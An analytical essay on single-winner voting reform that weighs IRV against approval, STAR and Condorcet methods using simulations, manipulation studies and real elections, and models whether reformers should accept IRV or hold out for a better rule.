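Ranked ballots can't show what would have happened under approval voting or STAR, because they don't record how much voters like each candidate. Researchers therefore simulate voters. A typical simulation places voters and candidates at points in a space of political opinions and assumes that voters are more satisfied with candidates closer to them. It then fills in ballots, finds each rule's winner and repeats the process thousands of times.

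The best-known VSE figures come from simulations that Jameson Quinn, a statistician and co-author of Wolk's paper on STAR, made public in 2017. Plurality scored between about 71% and 86%, and IRV between about 79% and 92%, depending on how many voters were strategic. Quinn (2017) posted a comparison of five rules, *Simplified VSE graph*, to a discussion group, where a reader noticed that plurality seemed to do substantially better than IRV if everyone voted strategically. Quinn thought universal strategic voting was unlikely.

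*Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, an older set of results on a website that campaigns for score voting, reports scores of 62% to 68% for plurality, 76% to 78% for IRV and 84% to 86% for approval voting when voters are honest. IRV's improvement over plurality was therefore between half and two-thirds of approval voting's. With strategic voters, IRV and plurality both scored about 39%, identical to two decimal places, probably because of the strategy that the program gave its voters. If all voters rank the front-runner they prefer first and the other last, one of the two wins a majority in the first round, as under plurality. The published figures come from only two of the 720 models that the program ran, so they don't summarize its results.

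Newer studies mostly agree on how IRV ranks. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, from the research firm Mathematica, found that Condorcet methods consistently outperformed all other rules and differed little from one another. Plurality and IRV did worse on every measure. The model left out strategic voting and ballot errors. *A Satisficing Voter Model*, a personal project that reruns VSE simulations with poorly informed voters and incomplete ballots, found that approval voting, STAR, score voting and Condorcet methods all come close to the best possible result when everyone votes strategically. Its author warns that the strategies may contain mistakes.

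In simulations with honest voters, IRV is nearly always more accurate than plurality and less accurate than the other main alternatives. The size of the gaps depends on choices the programmer has to make.

In the model behind Quinn's figures, about 9% of elections were center squeezes, while IRV failed in about 1% of the elections in Graham-Squire and McCune's data. A simulation with too many center squeezes will understate IRV's accuracy, at least for city elections, though it may be closer to the truth for a divided state.

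The frequency of Condorcet cycles depends even more on the model. Accurate Democracy reports that Merrill's simulations produced cycles in 47.5% of elections when 25 voters had random opinions about ten candidates, but in fewer than 1% when there were five candidates and 200 voters, most of them moderates. Wolk and colleagues rejected the random model because it creates too many cycles and the bell-shaped model because it creates too few. They instead grouped their voters into clusters, which can reproduce either pattern.

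IRV has more chances to eliminate the wrong candidate when more candidates run, as in Wolk and colleagues' simulations, which had six. The Equal Vote Coalition's *Election Accuracy* says STAR does particularly well in larger fields. But Alaska's general elections have at most four candidates, and usually only two or three have a realistic chance of winning.

Approval voting's score depends on how many voters approve more than one candidate. Quinn ran one version in which voters approved everyone they liked better than average, and another in which 60% approved only their favorite. On Alaska's real ballots, Begich would have won under approval voting if a little over a third of the voters who ranked a second choice had also approved it, assuming the same share for each candidate's supporters. That is about 1.25 approvals per ballot, while voters in St. Louis's three-candidate council races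 in 2021 averaged 1.1 or 1.2. Clelland concludes that Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting. Approval voting can therefore avoid a center squeeze, but only if enough voters approve more than one candidate.

**Who vote strategically, and how.** Quinn's all-strategic electorate hurts IRV most, and it is also the least realistic assumption in the simulations. Alaskans had an unusually good chance to learn from experience, because the same three candidates ran again in November 2022, three months after the special election. Anyone who had ranked Palin first and Begich second could see that Palin would probably lose to Peltola and that Begich might not. Yet Palin still finished ahead of Begich by about 5,000 votes. (By then Peltola had gained enough support to beat both of them one against one, so IRV elected the Condorcet winner.)

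The people who run simulations also tend to have a favorite rule. In 2017 Quinn was vice chair of the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, and in 2020 Quinn joined the Equal Vote Coalition's board. In Quinn's defense, Wolk and colleagues say that the early models came before serious campaigning for STAR, and that Quinn had hoped a different kind of rule, based on voters' median grades, would come out ahead. IRV also ranks low in Mathematica's study, so its low ranking probably isn't due to bias. The exact number of points between IRV and its rivals is much less certain.

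### IRV's resistance to strategy

Supporters of IRV can reply that a voting system's accuracy with honest voters is useful only if voters stay honest. The evidence that they do is stronger for IRV than for any of its main rivals.

*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) studies how often a group of voters could get a result they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly. To find how much support a leading candidate needs to be safe from such manipulation, the paper uses a simple model in which a share of voters have the same ranking and the rest rank the candidates at random.

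Suppose there are five candidates, 10% of voters share the ranking A>B>C>D>E, and the other 90% are spread evenly over all possible rankings. A then has 28% of first choices and each other candidate has 18%. But 45% of voters prefer B to A. Under plurality, if those voters all vote for B, B wins by 45% to 28%.

Under IRV the same group can't elect B. Since 55% of voters prefer A to B, A would beat B in the final pairing, so the group would have to get A eliminated before then. A's voters all prefer A to B, so none of them will join in. A has 28% of the vote when five candidates are left (the average is 20%), at least 32.5% when four are left (the average is 25%), and at least 40% when three are left (the average is 33.3%). A candidate with more votes than average can't be last, so A always reaches the final pairing, however the group votes.

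Durand calls a candidate like A a Super Condorcet Winner, meaning one who has an above-average share of first choices in every subset of the candidates. In very large electorates, even a tiny share of voters with the same ranking makes A safe under IRV. Under plurality with five candidates, that share must exceed 3/13, or about 23%.

The model is unrealistic, but data on real preferences support its results. Durand tested them on 162 American IRV elections and on 2,243 sets of film ratings by Netflix users, making several slightly altered copies of each. No group of voters could manipulate IRV in 96.3% of the election data and 95.9% of the Netflix data, and nearly all of these cases had a Super Condorcet Winner. However, many of the American ballots were incomplete, and the missing rankings had to be filled in at random.

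Strategic voting under IRV is also hard to carry out, even when it is possible. In Pierce County's 2008 race for county executive, supporters of the Republican Shawn Bunney who preferred Calvin Goings to the eventual winner, Pat McCarthy, could have elected Goings if between 14,792 and 26,481 of them had ranked him first. With fewer, Goings would still have been eliminated, and with more, Bunney would have been eliminated and McCarthy would still have won. Graham-Squire and McCune found that voters could have elected a compromise candidate this way in seven of their 182 races, but doubt that many people could have worked it out beforehand.

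Approval voting and STAR do worse on this measure. In earlier simulations on the same two datasets, groups of voters could manipulate both of them more often than they could any Condorcet method. Wolk and colleagues found that the best strategy under STAR gained a voter only about 2%, slightly less than betraying one's favorite did under IRV, but they measured something different. They averaged the benefit to a voter who follows a rule of thumb, including the times when it backfires. The earlier simulations tested whether a perfectly informed and coordinated group could succeed if nobody on the other side responded. Real campaigns are somewhere in between, since they can tell their supporters how to vote but can't see everyone else's ballots.

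A voting rule that resists strategic voting can still elect the wrong candidate. Alaska's voters seem to have ranked the candidates honestly, and the Condorcet winner lost. A center squeeze is also one of the few situations in which voters can get a better result under IRV by ranking another candidate above their favorite, which is called favorite betrayal. In Alaska, Begich would have won if 2,582 of the 34,049 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had put Begich first.

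### Keeping the ballot and changing the count

Reformers may be able to keep IRV's advantages and still get a Condorcet method's accuracy. Maskin thinks IRV is a great improvement on plurality but would make one change to the count. In each round, officials would compare the two candidates with the fewest votes and eliminate the one fewer voters prefer, rather than automatically eliminating the candidate in last place. Voters would fill in the same ballot as under IRV.

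In Alaska the bottom two were Begich and Palin. Begich wins the one-against-one comparison by 101,217 to 63,618, so Palin is eliminated, and Begich then beats Peltola. In Burlington the bottom two were Montroll and Kiss. Montroll beats Kiss and then Wright. This count can't eliminate a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner never loses a one-against-one comparison, and it still produces a winner when there is a cycle.

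Maskin defends Condorcet methods with a theorem about five principles, which he proved with the economist Partha Dasgupta. If everyone prefers A to B, B should not win. All voters should count equally, and so should all candidates. The choice between A and B should not depend on how voters rank C. There should always be a clear winner. No rule can satisfy all five for every possible set of preferences, but Dasgupta and Maskin proved that choosing the Condorcet winner satisfies them whenever any other rule does, and sometimes when the other rule doesn't. The theorem is a strong argument for anyone who accepts these principles, but they don't include later-no-harm or resistance to strategy.

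The evidence suggests that IRV reduces the need for strategy more than a Condorcet method would, contrary to another of Maskin's claims. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extends the simple model to all the standard ranked rules and covers Maskin's count in an appendix under the name "Viennot". The table shows how many voters must share the same ranking, in a large electorate with five candidates, to protect the leading candidate from any group voting strategically. The figure in the second row, for the hybrid of IRV and a Condorcet method, comes from Durand's earlier paper.

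| Rule | Share of voters needed |
|---|---|
| IRV | Almost none |
| IRV that stops when one candidate beats all others | Almost none |
| Runoff between the top two | 9% |
| Maskin's count, and several well-known Condorcet methods | 14% |
| Plurality | 23% |
| Borda count (points for each place in the ranking) | 50% |

Durand found that the thresholds predicted quite well how often groups could manipulate each rule in the Netflix and American data, although the model doesn't cover approval voting or STAR. Maskin's count resists manipulation better than plurality but clearly less well than IRV. The hybrid, which also elects any Condorcet winner, resists it as well as IRV does, because a Super Condorcet Winner protects both in the same way. A reformer who wants to change only the count should probably prefer the hybrid, even though Maskin's version is a little easier to describe as a small change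 to IRV.

Like every Condorcet method, both versions fail later-no-harm. If Alaska had used either one in August 2022, Begich would have won, partly because 47,407 Peltola voters ranked him second. If 37,600 of them had ranked only Peltola, Palin would have beaten Begich head-to-head, creating a cycle. Both Maskin's count and the hybrid would then have eliminated Begich and elected Peltola, so her campaign would have had a reason to tell its supporters not to rank anyone else.

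The tactic would have been risky. Four out of five of those voters would have had to cooperate, and the campaign would have needed to know that Peltola could beat Palin but not Begich. Some other Condorcet methods break a cycle by ignoring the narrowest defeat. Under one of those, if all 47,407 had ranked only Peltola, they would have elected Palin, their last choice.

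## Whether a first reform leads to a better one or blocks it

IRV and Condorcet methods can use the same ballot, so a city with IRV seems to need only a small change to get a more accurate count. Reformers disagree about whether adopting IRV leads cities to make that change or keeps them from making it.

### Stepping stone or barrier

In November 2020 Massachusetts voters rejected a measure to adopt IRV for most state and congressional elections. Before the vote, reformers who preferred approval voting or STAR had to decide whether to vote Yes, and some argued about it online.

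Those who leaned towards Yes thought IRV would make it easier to adopt a better rule later. Once some states stop using plurality, it is no longer the obvious default, and people get used to comparing voting rules. IRV's failures don't consistently favor one kind of party, so no party has a lasting reason to defend them. If third parties grow and the failures become more common, a second change should be politically possible.

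They also doubted that rejecting a weak reform would lead to a better one. Ballot campaigns depend on volunteers, contractors and temporary alliances, and most of these are gone after election day, whether the campaign wins or loses. A reformer who votes No can't save that effort for approval voting, and the next chance may be a generation away.

Thomas Knapp, an anarchist who prefers approval voting, made a more modest case for accepting IRV. In his Cato Unbound essay *An Incremental Win*, he hoped IRV would make Maine's voters happier, but considered its adoption a win either way because other reformers could learn from the results.

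Reformers who feared that a first reform would block a better one thought voters would consider the job done after one change, or refuse to try another system if the new one went badly. Because places rarely change their voting rules, a second-best rule might last a century, and waiting a few more years for a better one could do little harm by comparison.

eigentaylor, in *It's Time to Ditch RCV, Embrace Approval Voting*, describes moving from one side to the other. The blogger, a mathematician, used to think that anything was better than plurality, but now thinks RCV has "sucked all of the air out of the room" for better rules. Advocates spent more than $60 million in 2024 and lost nearly everywhere. The blogger also thinks that campaigners promised an end to spoilers, that Burlington and Alaska broke the promise, and that voters will now distrust every other reform. Reformers call this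 poisoning the well.

Aaron Hamlin, writing for the Center for Election Science, takes a milder view. He was glad that Maine had stopped using plurality but warned that overselling IRV could "sour voters to other alternative voting methods". If he is right, campaigners can reduce the damage by promising less, without changing the rule they support.

Supporters of proportional representation similarly disagree about whether IRV leads to larger reforms. Drutman once thought it might be a "gateway drug" to them, but no longer does. According to *Ranked Choice Voting is a False Idol*, the British Conservatives and the Canadian Liberals offered IRV in the 2010s to avoid larger reform, because it looked like a real change but would not make them face more competition. The essay adds that voters who see little benefit from IRV will blame reformers, who will then find it harder to ask for anything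 else.

### Lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard

The fear that IRV will last too long is about lock-in, which economists usually explain with typewriters. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s, became standard because of its early lead. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and US Navy tests in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days, but almost nobody switched. Economists call such a process path dependence because the outcome depends on the order of events as well as on the merits of the options.

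Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story in 1990. They argued that the Navy tests were badly designed, and that Dvorak, who stood to profit from the layout, had probably been involved in them. In a more careful government study in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did no better than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis reasoned that employers would have paid for the retraining if the gains had been as large as David believed, so QWERTY may have survived because it was good enough.

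Their criticism is a reason not to assume that whatever lasts must be inferior. But it is less reassuring about voting rules, because an employer who retrains typists benefits from their faster typing, whereas nobody owns a voting rule or makes money by replacing it. The politicians who would have to approve a replacement also won their seats under the existing rule. Switching from IRV to a Condorcet method would be fairly easy in practice, since voters could use the same ranked ballots and officials would mainly need new counting software. It could be much harder politically, because the status quo bias that protects IRV from repeal also makes it harder to improve.

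### A rule for deciding whether to hold out

A simple calculation can show what the two sides disagree about. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are assumptions.

Suppose that voters can have IRV now, and that a reformer would rather have some better system. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *x* is IRV's gain over plurality as a share of the better system's gain. If IRV is half as much of an improvement, *x* is 0.5.
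- *r* is the yearly discount rate, or how much less a gain is worth for each year of delay.
- *s* is the yearly chance of moving from IRV to the better system.
- *h* is the yearly chance of getting the better system directly from plurality.

Take the value of having the better system from today onwards as 1. A reformer who holds out can expect *h*/(*r* + *h*) of that value. With *h* and *r* both at 5%, for example, holding out is worth half as much as having the better system now. A reformer who accepts IRV can expect (*r*·*x* + *s*)/(*r* + *s*), which includes both the gain from IRV and the chance of moving on. Comparing the two shows that holding out wins only if

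*h* > (*r*·*x* + *s*)/(1 − *x*)

With *x* = 0.5 and *r* = 5%, the threshold is 5% a year if nobody ever moves on from IRV, which means an average wait of 20 years for the better system. If *s*, the yearly chance of moving on from IRV, is 2%, the threshold rises to 9% a year, an average wait of about 11 years. A reformer who expects to wait longer than the threshold implies should take IRV.

If the better system is at least as likely to follow IRV as to follow plurality (*s* ≥ *h*), and IRV is itself an improvement on plurality, holding out is never the better choice. Even if IRV locks out the better system entirely (*s* = 0), holding out makes sense only if that system is reasonably likely to be adopted from plurality.

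Waiting for a better system is easier to justify when reformers discount the future less. At a discount rate of 1% instead of 5%, with *x* still at 0.5 and no chance of moving on from IRV, a 1% yearly chance of getting the better system would be enough to justify waiting. Reformers who agree on every fact about voting rules can still disagree about the Massachusetts measure because they use different discount rates.

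### How much of the gain IRV captures

The threshold depends heavily on *x*, and published voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) scores give a rough estimate of *x*. *Why I Currently Only Support Approval* (eigentaylor, 2026) lists the range of scores for each rule in Quinn's simulations. The table uses the lowest score in each range and then the highest, with a discount rate of 5%.

| Better rule | Scores used | Plurality | IRV | Better rule's score | *x* | Threshold if *s* = 0 | Threshold if *s* = 2% |
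|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Lowest | 71 | 79 | 89 | 0.44 | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| Approval | Highest | 86 | 92 | 95 | 0.67 | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| STAR | Lowest | 71 | 79 | 91 | 0.40 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| STAR | Highest | 86 | 92 | 98 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Condorcet | Lowest | 71 | 79 | 86 | 0.53 | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Condorcet | Highest | 86 | 92 | 98 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 9.0% |

The comparison is crude, because a rule's best score may come from a different kind of electorate than its rival's. For example, plurality scores best when voters are strategic, and IRV when they are honest. The Equal Vote Coalition also gives a slightly narrower range for IRV, 80% to 91%. With that range, *x* for STAR would be 0.45 using the lowest scores and 0.42 using the highest.

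If *s* was zero, these figures imply that voting No made sense for a Massachusetts voter who preferred approval voting only if the state was likely to adopt it within 10 to 25 years on average. Six years after the vote, Massachusetts has adopted neither approval voting nor the rule on the ballot.

Other evidence gives very different values of *x*. In the simulations reported in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, IRV and plurality scored the same when every voter was strategic, so *x* was zero. If that were right, IRV would be worth adopting only as a step toward a better system. On real American ballots, IRV delivers about nine-tenths of the gain from a Condorcet method, so *x* is about 0.9. With that value and no chance of later replacing IRV, holding out would make sense only if reformers had a 45% chance each year of getting a Condorcet method directly from plurality,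 which no reformer could reasonably expect.

Critics reply that real ballots come mostly from one-party cities. They point to Atkinson, Foley and Ganz's simulations of polarized states, in which, according to eigentaylor, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner about 40% of the time. But in those simulations, every voter ranked all four candidates and knew exactly where each one stood.

*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* reports a new version of the earlier simulations with more realistic voters. The researchers placed voters according to how liberal or conservative they called themselves, instead of how strongly they identified with a party, and let many of them rank only one or some of the candidates. IRV's winners were then about as moderate as those of a Condorcet method. The researchers don't claim that their voters match any real electorate, and moderation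 is only one part of accuracy. Still, the result suggests that *x* is closer to the estimate from real ballots than the earlier simulations implied, at least when the better rule is a Condorcet method.

VSE also leaves out some of what reformers want. The Center for Election Science notes that it doesn't measure a rule's complexity or its effects on campaigns and on who decides to run. Someone who wants proportional representation so that more parties can win seats might put *x* at only 0.1, since IRV has done little for new parties. The threshold is then 0.6% a year if *s* is zero and 2.8% if *s* is 2%. This reformer's decision depends almost entirely on whether IRV makes proportional representation more likely.

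eigentaylor makes a stepping-stone argument too, but for approval voting. The blogger wants reformers to adopt approval voting now and consider STAR or a Condorcet method once voters trust the new system. For a supporter of STAR, the table's scores put approval voting's share of the gain at between 0.75 and 0.9, well above IRV's 0.4 to 0.5. Approval voting is therefore the better first step in places where both have the same chance of passing. But a reformer who rejects IRV because places never change their rules twice can't also count on approval voting to lead to STAR.

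### Repeal and poisoning the well

The rule so far assumes that a place keeps IRV until it adopts something better, but some places repeal it. Repeal lowers the value of adopting IRV first, since the gain ends early. Repeal alone doesn't change the threshold, because a city that repeals IRV and has the same chance of a better system as before is in the same position as a city that held out for one.

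A repeal that discredits other reforms is worse. In the most pessimistic case, the city never considers another voting rule. If *q* is the yearly chance of such a repeal, the threshold becomes

*h* > (*r*·*x* + *s*)/(1 − *x* + *q*/*r*)

With *x* = 0.5, *r* = 5% and *s* = 0, a 1% yearly chance of repeal lowers the threshold from 5% to 3.6%. A 5% chance lowers it to 1.7%, and holding out would then be worthwhile even if the average wait were 60 years.

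The repeal rate in the United States is closer to 1.1% a year. Counting from the year of each adoption, cities and counties have had IRV for a combined total of about 350 years, and four of them have repealed it. Two of those four later reversed course. Burlington restored IRV, and Ann Arbor's voters approved it again in 2021, 45 years after repealing it, although state law has kept them from using it. Pierce County and Aspen have not restored it. The most pessimistic case therefore exaggerates the harm of repeal within a city.

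Harm to reform in other places is harder to measure, and the formula leaves it out. The blogger eigentaylor's best evidence is the Make Elections Great Again Act, a bill in Congress. Its supporters present it as a ban on RCV, but eigentaylor says it would ban every rule except plurality. A backlash against IRV elsewhere could therefore stop a city that has never used IRV from adopting approval voting. North Dakota's ban is weaker evidence, because the legislator behind it objected to approval voting itself.

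A defeat can also make later reform harder. The United Kingdom has not held another national referendum on its voting system in the 15 years since it rejected IRV, and British Columbia's second and third votes on reform did much worse than its first. Reformers who oppose an IRV measure in the hope of something better may lower *h* if the measure is defeated. This matters for the Massachusetts argument because the results don't distinguish a No vote by a supporter of approval voting from one by a supporter of plurality.

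### What American cities did after adopting IRV

No American city, county or state appears to have moved from IRV to approval voting, STAR or a Condorcet method. Fargo and St. Louis switched directly from plurality to approval voting, and by September 2025 St. Louis was the only place still using it, according to Ballotpedia's *Ranked choice voting*. FairVote's *Comparing single-winner voting methods* describes Condorcet methods, score voting and STAR as untested in elections for public office.

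If a place with IRV had a 1% chance each year of moving to one of these rules, the chance of seeing no moves in 350 years would be about 3%, so *s* has probably been below 1%. That estimate is rough, because several places waited years before using IRV and neighboring cities influence one another. It also reflects how little people have tried to make such a move. Ballotpedia's *Local electoral systems on the ballot* records that voters in Minnetonka, Minnesota, rejected a repeal of IRV in 2023, but that vote was a choice between IRV and the old system. Nobody knows how a well-funded campaign to keep the ranked ballot and change the way it is counted would do.

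US cities have also rarely gone straight from plurality to approval voting. Of the more than 300 cities with over 100,000 people, two have adopted approval voting since 2018, which is less than 0.1% per city each year. Most of those cities never had a campaign for any reform, so the chance is higher where a strong local group exists, but it would have to be about 50 times the average to reach the 5% threshold.

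Proportional representation has a slightly better record. Portland, Oregon, the largest American city to adopt multi-winner ranked voting in recent years, did so without using IRV first. In 2022 its voters approved a charter that introduced both IRV for the mayor and the single transferable vote for a 12-member council. The city had previously elected its mayor and council members citywide, with a runoff if nobody won a majority in the primary. Nearby Benton County already used IRV, which may have made ranked ballots seem more familiar, but Portland is better evidence that voters will sometimes accept a large reform all at once.

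Portland, Maine, changed its voting system in steps. It adopted IRV for mayor in 2010, extended it to the council and school board in 2020, and voted in 2022 to count ranked ballots proportionally in multi-seat races. Few of its races fill more than one seat, so the last change has had little effect. Still, the 2022 vote shows that voters who know ranked ballots may accept a different way of counting them.

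### How long national systems last

Other countries have used IRV for longer, so their experience is a better guide to whether it lasts. The table covers its main uses in national and Canadian provincial elections.

| Place | Elections under IRV | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, House of Representatives | Since 1918 | Still in use |
| Ireland, president | Since 1945 | Still in use |
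| Alberta and Manitoba, outside the main cities | 1920s to 1950s | Plurality |
| British Columbia | 1952 and 1953 | Plurality |
| Papua New Guinea | 1964 to 1972 | Plurality, then IRV again from the 2000s |
| Fiji | 1999 to 2006 | Proportional representation |

None of these places replaced IRV with a more accurate single-winner rule. Three Canadian provinces and Papua New Guinea went back to plurality. Fiji adopted proportional representation, but only after a military coup and a new constitution, so it is a poor model for reformers.

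Australia's House has used IRV for 108 years. If the chance of replacing IRV were 2% each year, it would have about an 11% chance of lasting that long. At 1% each year, it would have about a 34% chance. One country can't establish a rate, but Australia's experience is consistent with the American record, in which moves from IRV to another single-winner rule are rare.

British Columbia shows that a voting rule can also be repealed quickly. The Liberals and Conservatives introduced IRV for the 1952 election so that their supporters could rank each other's candidates second and keep out the left-wing Co-operative Commonwealth Federation. Social Credit, until then a minor party, won the most seats. It won a majority a year later and restored plurality voting. Voters had learned to rank candidates, but this didn't prevent the repeal once the governing party no longer needed the ranked ballot.

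The strongest evidence that a first reform can lead to a better one comes from Australia's upper houses. From 1919 the Senate used ranked ballots with a winner-take-all count, so the leading party often won every seat in a state. After the 1946 election Labor held 33 of the 36 seats. In 1948 a Labor government that expected to lose power changed the count to the single transferable vote. Western Australia made a similar change to its upper house in 1987, and Victoria did so in 2003. Voters in all three places had already ranked candidates for decades, so they needed little retraining.

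But these changes took a long time and didn't spread to the lower houses. *Ranked Choice Voting is a False Idol* compares Western Australia's two houses in 2025, when the same voters elected both. In the lower house, which still uses IRV, Labor won 78% of the seats with 41% of the vote. In the upper house, it won 43% of the seats, and seven parties won seats. After nearly four decades of proportional representation in the upper house, the parties that benefit from IRV still haven't given it up in the lower house.

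Other systems have outlasted attempts to remove them. Ireland has elected its parliament by the single transferable vote since 1922, and voters refused to replace it with plurality in 1959 and 1968. New Zealanders voted to keep their proportional system in 2011. France is an exception. Its government introduced proportional representation for the 1986 election, and the next government abolished it within months.

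These cases suggest that the chance of a large reform varies from year to year, although the decision rule treats it as constant. Australia's Senate changed when a government feared defeat, and New Zealand's reform began after the party with the most votes lost two elections in a row. Drutman noticed a similar shift in the United States, where interest in proportional representation grew after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Holding out for proportional representation is most reasonable when such an opportunity already exists, because a campaign for IRV could then use up support for the larger change. In an ordinary year, reformers who hold out are mostly waiting for a crisis they can't predict.
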